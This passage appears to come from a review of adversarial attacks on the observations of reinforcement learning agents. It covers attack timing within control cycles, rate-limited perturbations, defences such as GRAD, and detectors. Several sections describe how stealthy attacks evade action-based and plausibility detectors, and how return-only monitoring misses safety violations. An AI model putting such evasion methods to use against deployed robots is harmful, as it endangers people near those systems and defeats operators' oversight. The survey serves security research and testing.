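Extra processing may not stop an attacker who plans for it either. In ARB4WM, Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that compression, smoothing and added noise gave Dreamer-style agents limited protection once the attacker optimised the perturbation with the defence in mind. A physical camera would be harder to overcome, because lighting and viewing angle alter the perturbation in ways the attacker can't fully predict.

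### Frames already in memory

FGSM normally computes a perturbation for all four frames in the stack, although three of them are already in the agent's memory. Tekgul and Marchal consider this unrealistic, because the attacker would have to rewrite that memory. They point out that an attacker who can do this doesn't need adversarial perturbations and can ruin the agent's performance by overwriting the memory with something else.

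The attack can work even if the attacker cannot change older frames again. The attacker can compute the gradient for the newest frame only and leave each older frame with the perturbation it received on arrival. This should weaken the attack somewhat, but Zhang and colleagues' attack on Pong succeeded against an undefended agent that read only the current frame.

A universal perturbation that is the same for every frame also avoids the problem, and Tekgul and Marchal found it effective at budgets of 0.006 and above. The version with four different patterns is less convenient because, if the stack moves forward one frame at a time, each frame passes through all four positions, and the attacker would have to change the pattern on frames the agent had already stored.

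### One control cycle

An attacker has little time to act between two observations. In 2017, Behzadan and Munir assumed that the attacker either acts faster than the agent samples its environment or delays the observation. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes existing frame-by-frame attacks as too slow for real-time use and proposes training a network to produce the perturbation in a single forward pass.

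Tekgul and Marchal's measurements contradict this for FGSM. They defined the time available as the interval between frames minus the time the agent needs to respond. The last column is a calculation that assumes each PGD step takes as long as FGSM:

| Agent | Time available | FGSM | Adding a precomputed universal perturbation | PGD steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 0.027 ms | 12 |
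| Pong, PPO | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 0.027 ms | 7 |
| Pong, A2C | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 0.027 ms | 7 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 0.029 ms | 25 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 0.024 ms | 22 |

FGSM uses between 4% and 13% of the available time. The ten-step attack common in evaluations would also fit within that time for three of the five agents. A 50-step attack on the Pong DQN agent would take about 65 milliseconds, or nearly four frames. The attacker would then have to delay the observation, which could itself harm the agent or reveal the attack.

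Some attacks are clearly too slow. One method averages gradients over the start of each new episode, which took five to seven seconds on Pong. On the DQN agent, more than 300 frames would pass before the perturbation was ready. Universal perturbations avoid this delay because the attacker computes them in advance, in about 10 to 140 seconds on Pong.

An attacker can also save time by acting less often. Kos and Song point out that fewer injections make an attack easier to carry out, and reusing one perturbation for ten frames, as they did, would give the attacker roughly ten times as long to calculate each one.

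These timings come from small policies on a computer with a dedicated graphics card. A gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass, so it takes longer than the policy's decision on the same hardware. If a large policy uses most of its control cycle, the attacker needs a faster machine to finish the attack in time. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a workstation ran both the policy and the attack, while the robot's onboard Raspberry Pi handled only the sensors and communication with the chassis.

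### How fast the perturbation may change

The usual budget lets a perturbation jump from +ε to −ε between one step and the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, consider this unrealistic and compare it to a strong wind that reverses direction at every step. They add a second limit, ε̄, on how much the perturbation may change:

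‖η_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖η_{t+1} − η_t‖ ≤ ε̄

Two perturbations within the budget differ by at most 2ε, so the second limit, ε̄, has an effect only when it is below 2ε. In most of the experiments, ε̄ was about ε/5, so a full reversal from −ε to ε takes about ten steps.

The researchers trained attackers with and without the second limit against PPO agents on five MuJoCo tasks. The limit sometimes made the attack stronger. An attacker with a tight limit considerably reduced the return of an agent with the WocaR-RL defence, and the return recovered as the limit became looser.

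This result probably means that the unrestricted attackers failed to find the best sequence of perturbations, since they could use every sequence available to a restricted attacker. They were networks trained by reinforcement learning, and a smaller set of choices makes good attacks easier to find. A steady push in one direction also tends to topple a robot, while alternating pushes partly cancel.

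Liang and colleagues also propose GRAD, a defence that trains an agent and an attacker against a growing collection of each other's earlier versions. Under attacks with the second limit, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest existing defence's. The earlier defences were therefore less robust than they had appeared in tests with unrestricted attackers.

Per-step gradient attacks can obey the same limit under an ℓ∞ norm if the attacker keeps every component of the perturbation within ε̄ of its previous value and within ε of zero. A universal perturbation that is the same for every frame satisfies any such limit once it is in place. Limits on the rate of change therefore don't rule out attacks on observations.

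### Who would notice

Making a change too small for a person to see helps an attacker only if a person looks at the frames the deployed policy receives. It's possible that nobody does, and software can check for patterns that a person would miss.

Tekgul and Marchal's detector monitors the agent's actions rather than its observations. It first learns from 12 normal episodes how often each action follows each other action, then uses 24 more to set an alarm threshold. During use, it compares the current episode with the learned pattern using KL divergence. On Pong, it detected all five attacks they tested on all three agents, with no false alarms.

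The detector was less reliable on other games. On Freeway, it was perfect for 12 of 15 combinations of attack and agent, but in the worst case it missed half of the attacked episodes. Some Freeway attacks changed only 20% to 30% of the actions. Breakout games often ended before the detector had enough actions to analyze. An attacker who knows about the detector could also perturb fewer frames, though the attack would then do less damage.

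Slow detection is a bigger concern for robots. The detector usually ignores the first 400 steps of an episode because its early estimates are unstable. When Fan and colleagues attacked a robot without access to the policy's weights, the robot left the track after a median of 93 steps. A detector with the same waiting period would still have been inactive.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a detector that checks whether each observation follows plausibly from the previous ones. It detected two existing kinds of observation attack almost every time on CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah when set to raise a false alarm in 3% of cases. Ten people who watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum also identified these attacks with high accuracy. The attacks used a large budget of 0.2, so these results don't show how easily a detector or a person would notice a change of one grey level in Pong.

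To avoid detection, Franzmeyer and colleagues designed attacks whose observations look like an ordinary episode. In the strictest version, the attacker shows the agent a false starting state, chosen so that false starting states occur as often as real ones would. At each later step, the attacker calculates how the agent's latest action would have changed the false state and shows the agent the result. Each observation then follows from the last under the normal laws of motion, but describes a simulated robot instead of the real one.

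A one-step example shows how much this weakens the attack. The environment starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and the agent earns 1 on average without interference. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then observes A twice as often as B, which reveals the attack. The attacker can keep the frequencies normal by lying every time the true state is A but only half the time when it is B. The agent then still observes A a third of the time, and its average return is 1/6.

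The researchers trained an attacker to lower the return while keeping the KL divergence between normal and attacked episodes below a threshold. The detector rarely caught it. The ten participants couldn't reliably tell its videos from normal ones, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference. The attacker also needed a model of how the environment behaves.

An operator who monitors only the return can also miss an attack completely. In Fan and colleagues' driving task, the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 at the largest attack budget, while speeding rose from 0.01 to 11.93 steps per episode. On one drone task, a larger budget raised the return from 829 to 964 and the number of violations from 9 to 256.

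### Easier ways to do harm

An intruder who can change the policy's input may also be able to replace its action, which requires no gradient and doesn't depend on how the policy responds to a changed input. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists attacks on actions and on the environment's dynamics alongside attacks on observations. Liang and colleagues, for example, trained attackers that add a limited perturbation to the action. An intruder with full control of the computer could also switch the policy off or replace its weights.

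Tekgul and Marchal exclude cruder changes to the input, such as swapping one video frame for another, because they are easy to detect. This is a fair reason to study small perturbations, but it depends on someone checking the frames. Without checks, a frozen video feed might do as much harm with far less work.

The per-step observation attack is most useful when the attacker controls a sensor or its data link but not the motors. It could also help hide the cause of a failure, since the robot's logged commands come from the genuine policy. Some systems check or limit actions before carrying them out. For instance, the controller in Fan and colleagues' driving task includes a filter on speed, so an attacker who replaced the action before the filter would face the same restriction as one who changed the observation.

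### Random noise and faulty sensors

A common defence of this research is that it is useful even if no attacker exists. Zhang and colleagues introduced their state-adversarial model by noting that an agent's input may contain natural measurement errors as well as adversarial noise. An agent that withstands the worst perturbation within a budget also withstands every sensor error within that budget. This is a good argument for robust agents, but an agent that fails under attack won't necessarily fail in ordinary use.

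Noise is much less likely to resemble an attack when a policy has more inputs. Suppose that noise moves every input up or down by exactly ε, and all the weights in the linear model have the same size. With Hopper's 11 inputs, noise matches the worst perturbation once in 2,048 steps on average. At eight milliseconds per step, that is about every 16 seconds, but two such steps in a row happen only about once in nine hours. With a frame stack's 28,224 inputs, the chance that noise shifts the model's output by even a tenth of the worst possible amount is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰.

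Tekgul and Marchal's Atari results agree with this calculation, since random noise did little harm at a budget where FGSM ruined almost every agent.

For robots with fewer inputs, noise can be a serious problem in its own right. Fan and colleagues counted safety violations per episode at a budget of 0.1, here with an attack that used the agent's own gradient:

| | Car, circle | Car, corridor | Drone, circle | Drone, corridor |
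|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Gradient attack | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

The attack causes roughly two to six times as many violations as noise, so on these tasks a successful attack is a rough warning that ordinary noise of the same size may also cause violations. For the physical robot, that warning would have been wrong. With twice the budget, an attack that used the robot's own gradient drove it off the track in all nine runs, while random noise did so in none of nine.

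Robustness to noise is also a poor predictor of robustness to attack. On the circling car, three types of training with perturbed observations reduced the violations caused by noise from 48 per episode to between 0.1 and 15. Under the attack that did not use the weights, the same agents still committed 65 to 72 violations, compared with 97 for the undefended agent. A penalty on changes to the action distribution worked better, reducing the violations under attack to 0.8 in the best case. But on a drone task, one such defence roughly halved the return when there was no attack.

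Independent random noise models some sensor faults poorly. A miscalibrated joint sensor, for example, has the same offset at every step, so its errors don't average out. Under the earlier assumptions, if every sensor on a Hopper had a random offset of size ε, one robot in 2,048 would have the worst combination at every step. Universal and slowly changing perturbations model such faults better than perturbations that the attacker recomputes at every step.

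### A test before deployment

The other main defence of this research is that a developer can use the attack to test an agent before releasing it. The developer already has the weights, can write to any part of the input, and can pause the simulator for as long as the calculation takes, so the objections about access and speed don't apply.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues present ARB4WM as this kind of test. A developer chooses the tasks and the type of attack, runs the agent under perturbation, and records its performance and what happens inside the network. The results are meant to show whether the agent fails under constant perturbation, whether it recovers once an early attack stops, and which part of the network is responsible. Wu and colleagues argue in their 2025 survey that researchers should investigate such weaknesses before reinforcement learning is widely used in industry and safety-critical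 work.

A failed test shows that harmful inputs exist close to normal ones. It doesn't measure how often they will occur, which depends on the sensors, the surroundings and who has access to the system. A developer whose agent only has to cope with ordinary faults should therefore also test it with realistic sensor errors and give those results more weight.

### Agents in service

Fan and colleagues' robot experiment comes closest to an attack on a deployed agent. It shows that the attack can work on real hardware in real time, but the researchers trained the policy themselves, ran it on their own track and gave the attack direct access to the policy's input. Franzmeyer and colleagues worked only in simulation and name real-world demonstrations as a goal for future research.

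None of the studies described here documents a gradient attack on the observations of an agent in commercial or public use. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A robot driven off course by a perturbed observation could look like one with a faulty sensor, and an operator who didn't store the policy's exact inputs would have little chance of telling the difference.
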